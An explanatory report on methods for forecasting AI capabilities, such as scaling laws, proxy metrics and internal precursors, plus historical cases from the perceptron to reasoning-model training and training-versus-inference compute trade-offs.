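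The harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance, is the subject of work by Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of the task and found that a fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, than an ordinary one. More examples move the starting point further. By varying the number of examples and extrapolating back to the handful that fit in a prompt, they could estimate where a model without fine-tuning would start to succeed:

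score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pre-training loss and D is the number of examples. E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score before that point, and A determines how fast the score rises afterwards. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which performed close to chance on four benchmarks. They then compared the predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had acquired the abilities. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, their standard for success, and several were much closer. That standard is loose, because going from 3 to 13 billion parameters on the same text lowers the loss by only about 0.10, according to the corrected Chinchilla constants.

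To test how early the procedure works, they removed the most advanced saved versions and repeated the fit. They could still predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than it takes to appear on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The figures were only 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a common-sense test. If the compute of the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, this gives about five months to a year of warning.

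They also predicted when models would begin to succeed on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all Llama-2 models scored close to zero. Their forecast was that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a much larger Llama-2 model trained on the same data. The procedure has another drawback for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning a model on working cyberattacks might show when its successors will be able to write them, but it also teaches the current model to write them.

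### The best score for a given amount of compute

Most deployed models have gone through post-training, which can greatly change their abilities without changing their pre-training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and current post-training. They used public scores for about 5,000 models and tested about 2,400 more.

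For each of six benchmarks, a fitted S-shaped curve, called a capability boundary, relates scores to the logarithm of compute. The curve is placed so that 98% of the models fall below it, rather than at the single best model, so that a few odd results don't determine its position. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, the boundary is at 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics collection) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

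The group divided the models into four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025, fitted the boundary on each period and checked it on the next. If a boundary still holds, about 2% of the newer models should score above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that target, which is a loose match because it allows anything from zero to 4%. Over all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not use compute. Compute clearly helped, but the forecasts were easy ones because each covered only the following three months and only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used.

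A longer comparison, with models released between April 2024 and March 2026, gave similar results: nearly all the new scores still fell below the old boundaries, except in mathematics. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated how the best score for a model of fixed size had changed over time. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, an exam that mostly tests knowledge. A forecast based on model size alone would have badly underestimated progress in mathematics, even for models no larger than the earlier ones.

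The boundary also moved on IFEval, though less than in mathematics. Base models score far below the boundary on both benchmarks, so much of the best scores comes from post-training. On MMLU-Pro, where the boundary was stable between periods, base models already score close to it. This suggests that compute predicts abilities well when they come from pre-training but poorly when they depend on changing post-training methods.

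Zhang and colleagues also ran an analysis like Ruan and colleagues' and again found that three weighted sums captured most of the differences between models. This time, only the first sum rose clearly with compute. If that is right, forecasters may be able to use a model's planned compute to predict roughly how good it will be in general, but much less reliably whether it will be unusually strong at, for example, programming.

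### What can tiny models predict?

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model an expert's written solution and record its predictions for each next token. One simple measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. Ten such measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxy metrics from a single pass through the text, without the model having to produce an answer. The experts were strong AI models, but human solutions would also work.

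The first test ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The researchers used results on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the proxy metrics, then ranked the models on the other two, and repeated this for every possible pair. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. The best single proxy metric reached only 0.54, so the result depends heavily on having scores from similar tasks to choose the combination.

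In the second test, they tried to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best one-billion-parameter model. Using models with only 4 million parameters, they ranked more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Getting the same accuracy from the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute, because models this small score close to chance on most questions.

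Their third test used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish many saved versions, to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. The proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others their error was 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. The test also covered only a single training run. Patel and colleagues did not extrapolate scores on hard reasoning problems or test the procedure on agents, which are the cases where a forecast would be most valuable.

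Other researchers have found that results from very small models often fail to carry over to large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues argued that the main reason is poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. One example is the learning rate, which determines how much the weights change at each step. The group fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations they saw an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

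Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. In these experiments, 7.9% of the combinations of settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations would find a good one 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Badly tuned small models perform worse than they could, by varying amounts, which distorts any curve fitted to their results.

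Even with good tuning, extrapolation has limits. The successful test covered an eightfold increase in parameters, or about a sixtyfold increase in compute if training data grows at the same rate. Beyond that range, laws fitted to separate samples of runs soon gave different predictions, mostly because their estimates of the lowest possible loss differed. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer. One scaled better over the range they tested, but which one they predicted would perform better at much larger scales depended on whether they assumed that both had the same lowest possible loss.

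These experiments predict loss, and the group had earlier found that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. The group therefore relies on loss corresponding to ability when the pre-training data stays the same. On several easy tasks, its two versions of the transformer had similar scores whenever they had similar losses. A developer can therefore use small models to choose a better design without knowing what abilities it will bring. Loss is no longer a reliable guide to ability once the data changes. Patel and colleagues' ranking of training texts partly addresses this problem, but so far only for small models and multiple-choice questions.

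### Warnings from inside a training run

Because identical models can acquire the same ability at different times, or not at all, one small model's failure is weak evidence that others of its size will also fail. Researchers may still be able to predict the timing in a particular run by watching how the network changes. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author study dated July 2026, Howe tried this for the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying. Baherwani and colleagues traced that ability to two kinds of attention head, one of which attends to the previous token. That kind forms first, so Howe used its formation as a precursor, an internal change that comes before the ability.

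Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. A program raised an alarm when the precursor became strong enough. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The rank correlation between the time of the alarm and the time the model learned to copy was 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, which amounts to detecting the change as it happens.

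A useful alarm also has to avoid false positives. Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn to copy, because either their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. He then finalized the rule, including a prediction interval 300 steps wide, before applying it to new runs with a wider model and with a different language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with the wider model and in 9 of 10 with the different language.

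The original rule failed in two further experiments. In the first, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful on its own. The precursor then formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, so every alarm was false. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. In the second, he changed the training settings, and halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times longer, so a fixed prediction of 975 steps would have failed.

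Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, regardless of the settings. If the alarm came at step 5,000, the ability would appear around step 5,950. The rule then held in all five new runs at another learning rate, but five is a small sample, and Howe has no established explanation for the ratio.

The study is careful, but it covers only one simple ability in tiny models, and researchers already knew the mechanism behind it. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. He registered the predictions in his own public code repository, with no outside oversight. Other researchers could try the rule on the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used, but for most of training those models' weights are available only every 1,000 steps, about as long as the entire warning period in Howe's study.

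Even if the ratio held for a frontier model, the warning for an ability that appears on day 60 of training would come around day 51. Those nine days could give a developer time to pause the run or prepare extra tests, but a government could do little in that time.

### New recipes and unnamed abilities

The procedures differ in what a forecaster has to know about an ability beforehand and in how far ahead researchers have tested them.

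| Procedure | What the forecaster needs | How far ahead the tests reached |
|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws | Weaker models' scores on the task, and the target model's scores on standard benchmarks | Models released up to four months after the forecast |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Prescriptive scaling | Many models' scores on the task | The next three months in the main test, within the known range of compute |
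| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and some benchmark scores | 18 times as many steps in one run |
| Small-scale experiments | No knowledge of the ability, but they predict only loss | About 60 times the compute |
| Internal precursors | A known mechanism and a sign that it is forming | About the last sixth of the time before the ability appears |

A new training recipe can make these procedures' predictions wrong because their constants were fitted to data from earlier models. If developers find a better way to train, the same compute or loss may lead to a different score, and the old data don't show how different. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new recipe or architecture could raise their boundary. They could fit a new one after noticing that too many new models scored above it, but those models would already exist. Snell and colleagues likewise warn that their predictions may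 not carry over to other architectures or ways of training. Architecture can make a large difference. On one artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues found that a network without attention was about ten times better than a transformer at learning which inputs to use.

All the procedures that predict an ability begin with a test for it, examples of it, or knowledge of how it works, so they cannot be applied to an ability that nobody has named. Anthropic's browser test met that condition in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already succeeded on it twice. To predict GPT-6 Astra's claimed ability to work out another model's purpose from its weights, someone would first have had to think of testing for it. Combining many benchmarks does not solve this problem. Ruan and colleagues' three sums describe a model's general strengths, but without any scores on the new task, a forecaster cannot tell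 how much weight to give each sum.

A change in training recipe does not always ruin a forecast. Four of Zhang and colleagues' six boundaries stayed fairly stable while developers kept changing their post-training, and Ruan and colleagues' formulas worked on newer models from several companies. Patel and colleagues ranked models with six different kinds of post-training. But all three groups were predicting scores on familiar tasks, and the clearest failure was in mathematics, where post-training contributed a lot.

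The closest thing to a counterexample is the correspondence between loss and ability that Lourie and colleagues rely on. Among models trained on the same data, it holds across architectures and covers abilities that no one has tested. If one model reaches a certain loss and turns out to have a surprising ability, a developer can expect another model with the same data and loss to have it too. But developers can't use the correspondence to tell what the ability will be until some model has reached that loss.

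## What was expected of earlier AI methods, and what did they deliver?

Scaling laws and tests on smaller models work best while developers keep using the same method. The main evidence on what happens when the method changes is historical. Between the perceptron of 1958 and the prompting methods of 2022, developers and critics often said publicly what they expected before the results were in. Some named the right ability, and one came close to the right year, but the ability often came from a different method.

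### The perceptron and expert systems

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A grid of light sensors sent signals through random connections to a layer of units, which drove a response such as "square" or "circle". Units gained strength each time they were active, and the units that drove the chosen response gained the most. An experimenter could therefore teach the machine by forcing the right response.

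Rosenblatt made precise predictions about this narrow task. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a perceptron with 100 units for each response should recognise a shape from its training set with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities should approach 0.887. He reported that simulations on an IBM computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

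He was much vaguer about what else the method could do. He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that automatic translation of speech was one stage further off. He also mentioned writing abstracts for libraries, flying aircraft and describing other planets from a spacecraft. He expected no practical applications soon and thought the next stage might take two years or ten.

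Newspapers were less cautious. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July 1958, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The Times also described an embryo computer that would one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the newsletter Transformer. Reporters may not have invented this prediction, since Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes a similar claim about conscious machines to Rosenblatt himself.

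In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that simple perceptrons, in which each unit receives input from only a small part of the image, cannot tell whether a figure is connected. Funding and interest moved elsewhere. A neural network read handwritten postcodes in 1989, 31 years after Rosenblatt's article, and much of the rest of his list took more than half a century and far larger networks. Rosenblatt was roughly right about what neural networks would eventually do, but nobody could have used a forecast like his for planning.

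The rival approach was to write down human knowledge as rules. Transformer describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The best-known such program was Stanford University's MYCIN. In a blind test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists found 65% of its treatment choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. MYCIN worked as intended but never entered routine hospital use.

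Such programs, known as expert systems, attracted heavy investment in the 1980s, and in 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers designed for this kind of reasoning. At a conference panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the Japanese programme would achieve nothing and every AI start-up would fail within five years. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s and the Japanese programme ended without commercial success, though the outcome was not quite as bad as McDermott's worst case. The rules covered only what experts could put into words, and success in one field of medicine did not transfer to others.

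### Images

Convolutional networks, a type of neural network that scans an image for small patterns and combines them into larger ones, could read postcodes in 1989 but had fallen out of favour by the mid-1990s. Their remaining supporters believed that larger versions would work with enough data, according to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). In *Helping robots see the big picture*, Yann LeCun, who had built the postcode reader, likewise says the method was delayed because researchers in the 1980s had neither the computers nor the millions of labelled images it needed.

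The images came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators assembled by paying tens of thousands of people online to check pictures. In its 2012 competition, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They forecast that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The best error rate on ImageNet did fall, from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, according to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), though better network designs also contributed.

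On 22 October, weeks after that competition, Andrej Karpathy (2012) wrote in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* that the field was "really, really far away". His example was a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his toe on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice, among other things, that some of the people are reflections in mirrors.

Karpathy's post was about understanding a scene, and the networks of 2012 only labelled objects, so their success that year did not prove him wrong. OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining a visual joke in March 2023, more than ten years later, and that model combined image input with language pre-training. The winning method of 2012 was a large part of the solution, but extrapolating the ImageNet error rate would have revealed little about when a machine would understand a visual joke.

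### Go

Experts and enthusiasts made unusually many forecasts with specific dates for the board game Go. A similar forecast for chess had already failed. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force, examining about 200 million positions per second.

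Go looked much harder than chess because a player has about 200 possible moves per turn instead of about 35, and because it is difficult to tell who is ahead. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans. David Fotland, who had written one of the best Go programs, called brute force "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. According to the article, a computer champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as human intelligence.

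Ten years later Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, disagreed on both points. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that brute force could produce a world-champion Go program within ten years. Looking twelve moves ahead with 200 choices at each move means searching about 4 × 10^27 positions. Hsu argued that known shortcuts reduce the effective number of choices to about the fourth root of 200, or 3.8, which leaves about 8 million positions. Evaluating each of these might require searching up to a million more, or 8 × 10^12 in all. Hsu expected hardware to reach a trillion positions per second, which would complete the search in eight seconds.

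Meanwhile, other researchers had found a method that did not require judging positions. Monte Carlo tree search, which they began applying to Go around 2005, plays out thousands of random games from each candidate move. If one move leads to a win in 73% of them and another in 54%, the program prefers the first and explores its consequences further. By July 2014 a program of this kind could beat a top professional who gave it a head start of four stones. In *Go-bot, Go*, Jonathan Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) reported that progress had slowed. They still expected the method, with some added knowledge of the game, to match grand masters "eventually", and they did not mention neural networks.

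Fifteen months later, in October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) explains how the program combined Monte Carlo search with two neural networks. The first learned from 30 million human moves to predict a strong player's next move, then improved through reinforcement learning in games against itself. The second estimated the winner from a position, so the search didn't have to continue to the end of the game. Deep Blue had examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

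Hsu was therefore right about the date, with about a year and a half to spare, but wrong about the method. The 2014 forecast included one of the right ingredients but no date. Silver and Hassabis write that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years, but they don't name any of them, and Hsu's article shows that at least one prominent specialist had expected a much shorter wait.

### From games to general agents

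Many researchers cared about games mainly as a route to more general abilities. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed testing general intelligence on a broad sample of games. By 2014 DeepMind's programs had used reinforcement learning to learn dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Silver and Hassabis hoped that AlphaGo's methods would one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease.

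OpenAI went furthest with this idea. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform with a thousand games, websites and other programs, where an AI agent saw the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could be applied to robotics and language. Jack Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, expected environments and computation to be the new strategic battleground, "rather than static datasets".

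Agents did learn to play games well. In April 2019 OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years against itself. But Shunyu Yao, who later worked at OpenAI, recalls in *The Second Half* that what agents learned in one domain did not transfer to another, and that OpenAI never came close to solving computer use this way. He thinks the agents lacked language pre-training, which gives an agent general knowledge before it begins to act. That knowledge came from large, static text datasets, the kind of data Clark had expected to matter less.

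OpenAI's announcement hinted at this. Agents learning by trial and error struggled on some browser tasks because they almost never succeeded by chance and so had little success to learn from, but they could do the same tasks after imitating recordings of people. Few readers in 2016 could have inferred that internet text would supply most of what was missing.

The goal of having AI operate a computer outlasted the method first used to pursue it. A member of the team behind ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that operates a computer, told The Decoder that the project traced back to about 2017 and that its codename for computer use was "World of Bits 2", after OpenAI's early browser experiments. Similarly, DeepMind's striking success in predicting the shapes of proteins in 2020 came from a network that learned from known structures, not from AlphaGo's kind of self-play.

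### From translation to reasoning in steps

The transformer began as a better way to translate. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, but the transformer uses attention to relate all the words at once, so chips can process them in parallel. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google beat earlier single models on two standard translation tests. They planned to apply the design to other tasks and to images, audio and video, but they did not predict that a large enough transformer would learn new tasks from a few examples.

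By January 2020, transformers trained to predict the next word could write fluent paragraphs. That month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* that such models lacked real understanding and that the field should try other approaches. Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A user could put a few solved examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its weights.

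OpenAI had expected, in general terms, that larger models would be better at learning tasks from their prompts. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of this ability, and the GPT-3 paper states the hypothesis that it would grow with scale. Performance on individual tasks improved less regularly. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions in the test right and 80% of the three-digit ones, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions right and less than 10% of the three-digit ones. Whether such gains count as jumps is part of the dispute over emergent abilities.

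In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large language models solve more problems if the examples in the prompt show the intermediate steps. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, doesn't change the network or its training. In a later version of the paper, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 57% of the school math problems in GSM8K with the method and 18% without it. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so testing the method only on small models would have suggested that it was useless.

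Three months before Wei's paper, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had published an estimate that, if the trend for fine-tuned models continued, a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80% on the same test. They called the extrapolation naive. By the spring of 2022, PaLM had reached 74% with about one eighteen-thousandth as many parameters, by writing out many chains of steps and taking the most common answer. The forecast was based on one way of using a model, and a better way made it irrelevant within months. In 2022 a prompt was enough to make a model reason in steps, and developers later trained models to do so.

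### A method that is still waiting

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a capsule network, which groups neurons into capsules that represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. Convolutional networks tend to lose information about position and orientation. The capsule network did very well on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones. On small colour photographs its error rate was 10.6%, about the same as when researchers first tried convolutional networks on those pictures.

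Hinton and his co-authors thought there were fundamental reasons to consider capsules the better approach, but expected that capsules would need many more small insights to overtake a highly developed technology. By the end of 2022 they had not done so, and the leading image systems used convolutional networks or transformers. In 2019 two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, pointed out that existing chips and software ran capsule networks poorly. The results so far cannot show whether capsules are a poor idea or are in the position that convolutional networks were in around 1995.

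### The cases side by side

The delay in the table runs from the stated expectation, or from the earlier model where nobody had stated one.

| Method | First purpose | Stated expectation | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Recognising simple shapes | 1958: reading, obeying speech, later translation | Much larger neural networks did all of these | 31 years for postcodes, over 50 for much of the rest |
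| Expert systems | Specialist advice | 1982: basis of a ten-year national programme | Useful in narrow fields, no general ability | Not fulfilled |
| Convolutional networks | Reading handwriting | Mid-1990s: larger versions will work with enough data | Best at image recognition from 2012 | About 17 years |
| Brute-force search in Go | Chess | 2007: champion within ten years | AlphaGo became champion by a different method | 9 years for the ability |
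| Deep reinforcement learning | Atari and board games | 2016: could help with climate and disease | Champion at Go and Dota; the 2020 protein result used another method | Not fulfilled by 2022 |
| Universe's game-trained agents | Using any computer program | 2016: a major step towards general intelligence | Language models later made such agents practical | Over 8 years for the ability |
| Transformer | Translation | 2017: other tasks, images, audio, video | Basis of general-purpose language models | 3 years to GPT-3 |
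| Examples in the prompt | New tasks without fine-tuning | 2020: improves with scale | Confirmed by GPT-3 | None |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Multi-step problems | None found for the prompt itself | Tripled PaLM's score on school math | Up to 20 months after GPT-3 |
| Capsule networks | Image recognition | 2017: better in the long run, after more work | No leading system used them by 2022 | Not fulfilled by 2022 |

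People often draw three lessons from this history, and the table gives each of them only partial support.

Some earlier AI methods became important for abilities their makers had not aimed at. The transformer began as a translation system and became the basis of models that write programs. Deep reinforcement learning is arguably another example, since developers now use it to train language models. But convolutional networks were designed for images and proved useful there, AlphaGo was designed to play Go and did so, and the GPT-3 paper tested for the ability that made the model famous.

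Another lesson is that good methods can go years without enough compute or data to work well. The perceptron and the convolutional network are the clearest examples. But more computation of the same kind would not have given Universe's agents general knowledge, and expert systems did not become general as computers got faster.

The third pattern is that people discover abilities after training. Chain-of-thought prompting is the clear case, although the 20 months in the table are an upper limit because PaLM was new in 2022 and the versions of GPT-3 in Wei's experiments had received further training since 2020. GPT-3's arithmetic partly fits. The other methods could hardly have fitted. A Go program, for example, has one task that its developers measure constantly, whereas a language model accepts any request, so nobody can test everything before its release. This pattern may therefore be more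 relevant to the next few years than its two cases out of ten suggest.

With both Go and Universe, forecasters tied an ability to a method that failed, and another method produced the ability anyway. A planner who had dismissed champion-level Go because brute force was making no progress would have been surprised in 2016. The term P(capability anyway) in the formula for combining forecasts is the probability of this happening.

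### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All these counts come from a list that someone compiled already knowing how each method turned out. Researchers have proposed thousands of methods, and most never attracted headlines, a prize match or a forecast worth quoting. Including disappointments such as expert systems, Universe and capsule networks makes the list a little more representative, but these are also famous.

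Suppose researchers propose 100 promising methods and ten eventually succeed, six of them after a decade of neglect. A historian who studies only the ten successes will find that 60% were neglected first. But if 54 of the 90 failures were also neglected for a decade, then 6 of the 60 neglected methods succeeded, or 10%, the same rate as for the other 40. The success of convolutional networks after years of neglect is therefore not by itself a reason to invest in capsule networks.

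The statements that are still quoted are also a selected sample. After AlphaGo's success, Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* repeated Hut's estimate of a hundred years, and an astrophysicist's very wrong estimate makes a better story than a chip designer's nearly correct one. Rosenblatt's own warning about practical applications is less well known than the newspaper's report of a conscious machine. The belief that convolutional networks only needed more data is known from accounts written after 2012, when it had turned out to be true. Such accounts rarely record what the same people believed about methods that failed. Scoring forecasts fairly requires collecting them before the outcome is known, including the unremarkable ones.

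The date when a method delivered is also a matter of choice. Counting from 1958, the perceptron took 31 years to deliver if the milestone is reading postcodes (1989), 54 if it is ImageNet (2012), and 62 if it is GPT-3 (2020). A table drawn up in 2005 would have listed convolutional networks among the disappointments.

Ten cases would be too few to estimate how common a pattern is, even if they were a random sample. If a pattern appears in two of ten independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 3% to 56%. These cases are also not independent. Eight of the ten are neural networks or ways of using them, they drew on the same growth in computing power, and a few people, such as Hinton and Sutskever, appear more than once.

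A list made in advance would avoid some of these problems. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, observe that each dominant approach in AI seemed like the end point while it was dominant, and that its successor was often obvious only in retrospect. They name six candidates for the next approach, including combinations of neural networks with logic, chips modelled on nerve tissue, and quantum computing. They call these futures possible but not necessarily likely, and give no dates or probabilities. In ten years a historian will be able to count how many of the six failed, which nobody can do for the methods that seemed equally promising in 1958 or 2012.

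## Did anyone foresee what training models to reason would do?

Some people foresaw part of it. By July 2023 two researchers had estimated how much training compute could be replaced by running a model longer on each question. In June 2024 a widely read essay described a method close to the one OpenAI released three months later. Neither forecast covered when the method would arrive or what scores it would reach. Several groups have since fitted curves to the results of training models to reason, and these curves predict well over short extrapolations, mainly on the kind of problem used in training.

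### How a model learns to reason

Chain-of-thought prompting got large models to write out their steps, and a reasoning model learns to do so through practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had only had pre-training and gave it no human examples of reasoning. To train this first version, R1-Zero, they repeated four steps:

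1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic.
2. A program checks the final answer or tests the code. A correct result earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
3. The program compares the 16 attempts at the same question. From each attempt's reward it subtracts the average of the 16, then divides by their standard deviation.
4. The training process adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely. Limits on each adjustment stop the model from changing too much at once.

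Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that already succeeds sometimes. A model with a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 93% of the time, while a model with a 0.1% chance will do so less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's browser agents had this problem in 2016 because they almost never succeeded by chance.

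R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The checker never scored the reasoning, but the model's reasoning grew longer, and the model increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt late in the training, answer lengths and scores both jumped. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the final model, R1, with several thousand example conversations, more fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning. R1 scored slightly higher on AIME 2024, at 79.8%.

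Developers can use more compute for this training, for inference, or for both. The training took little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), or 3.75% of the compute for its pre-training. Ten times as much would have raised the total training compute by only about a third. R1-Zero also did better with more inference compute. Its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek had it answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer. But this method takes 16 times as much compute for every question, for as long as the model is in use.

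### The exchange rate between training and inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provided the first good measurements of how much extra inference compute helps. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Like AlphaGo, the programs combined a network with a tree search, so Jones could make a trained program stronger by letting it search a larger tree.

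On a nine-by-nine board, a program given ten times more training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. A hundred times more search improved play about as much as fifty times more training. Jones had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later used his data to show that a fitted curve could extrapolate the benefit of further search.

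In their July 2023 Epoch AI report, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson asked whether language models allowed similar trades between training and inference compute. They combined evidence from several techniques, including tree search, chain-of-thought prompting, and generating many answers and keeping the best. They expected the rate of exchange to depend on the task.

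| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that call for a sequence of steps or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with solutions that are cheap to check, such as code with tests or formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

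GPT-4 was trained with roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore concluded that, with enough inference compute, GPT-4 could on some tasks match a model larger than any in existence. They also expected companies to sell cheap versions widely and keep more capable, expensive ones for internal use or a few customers. Safety researchers could use the expensive versions to see capabilities before they became common.

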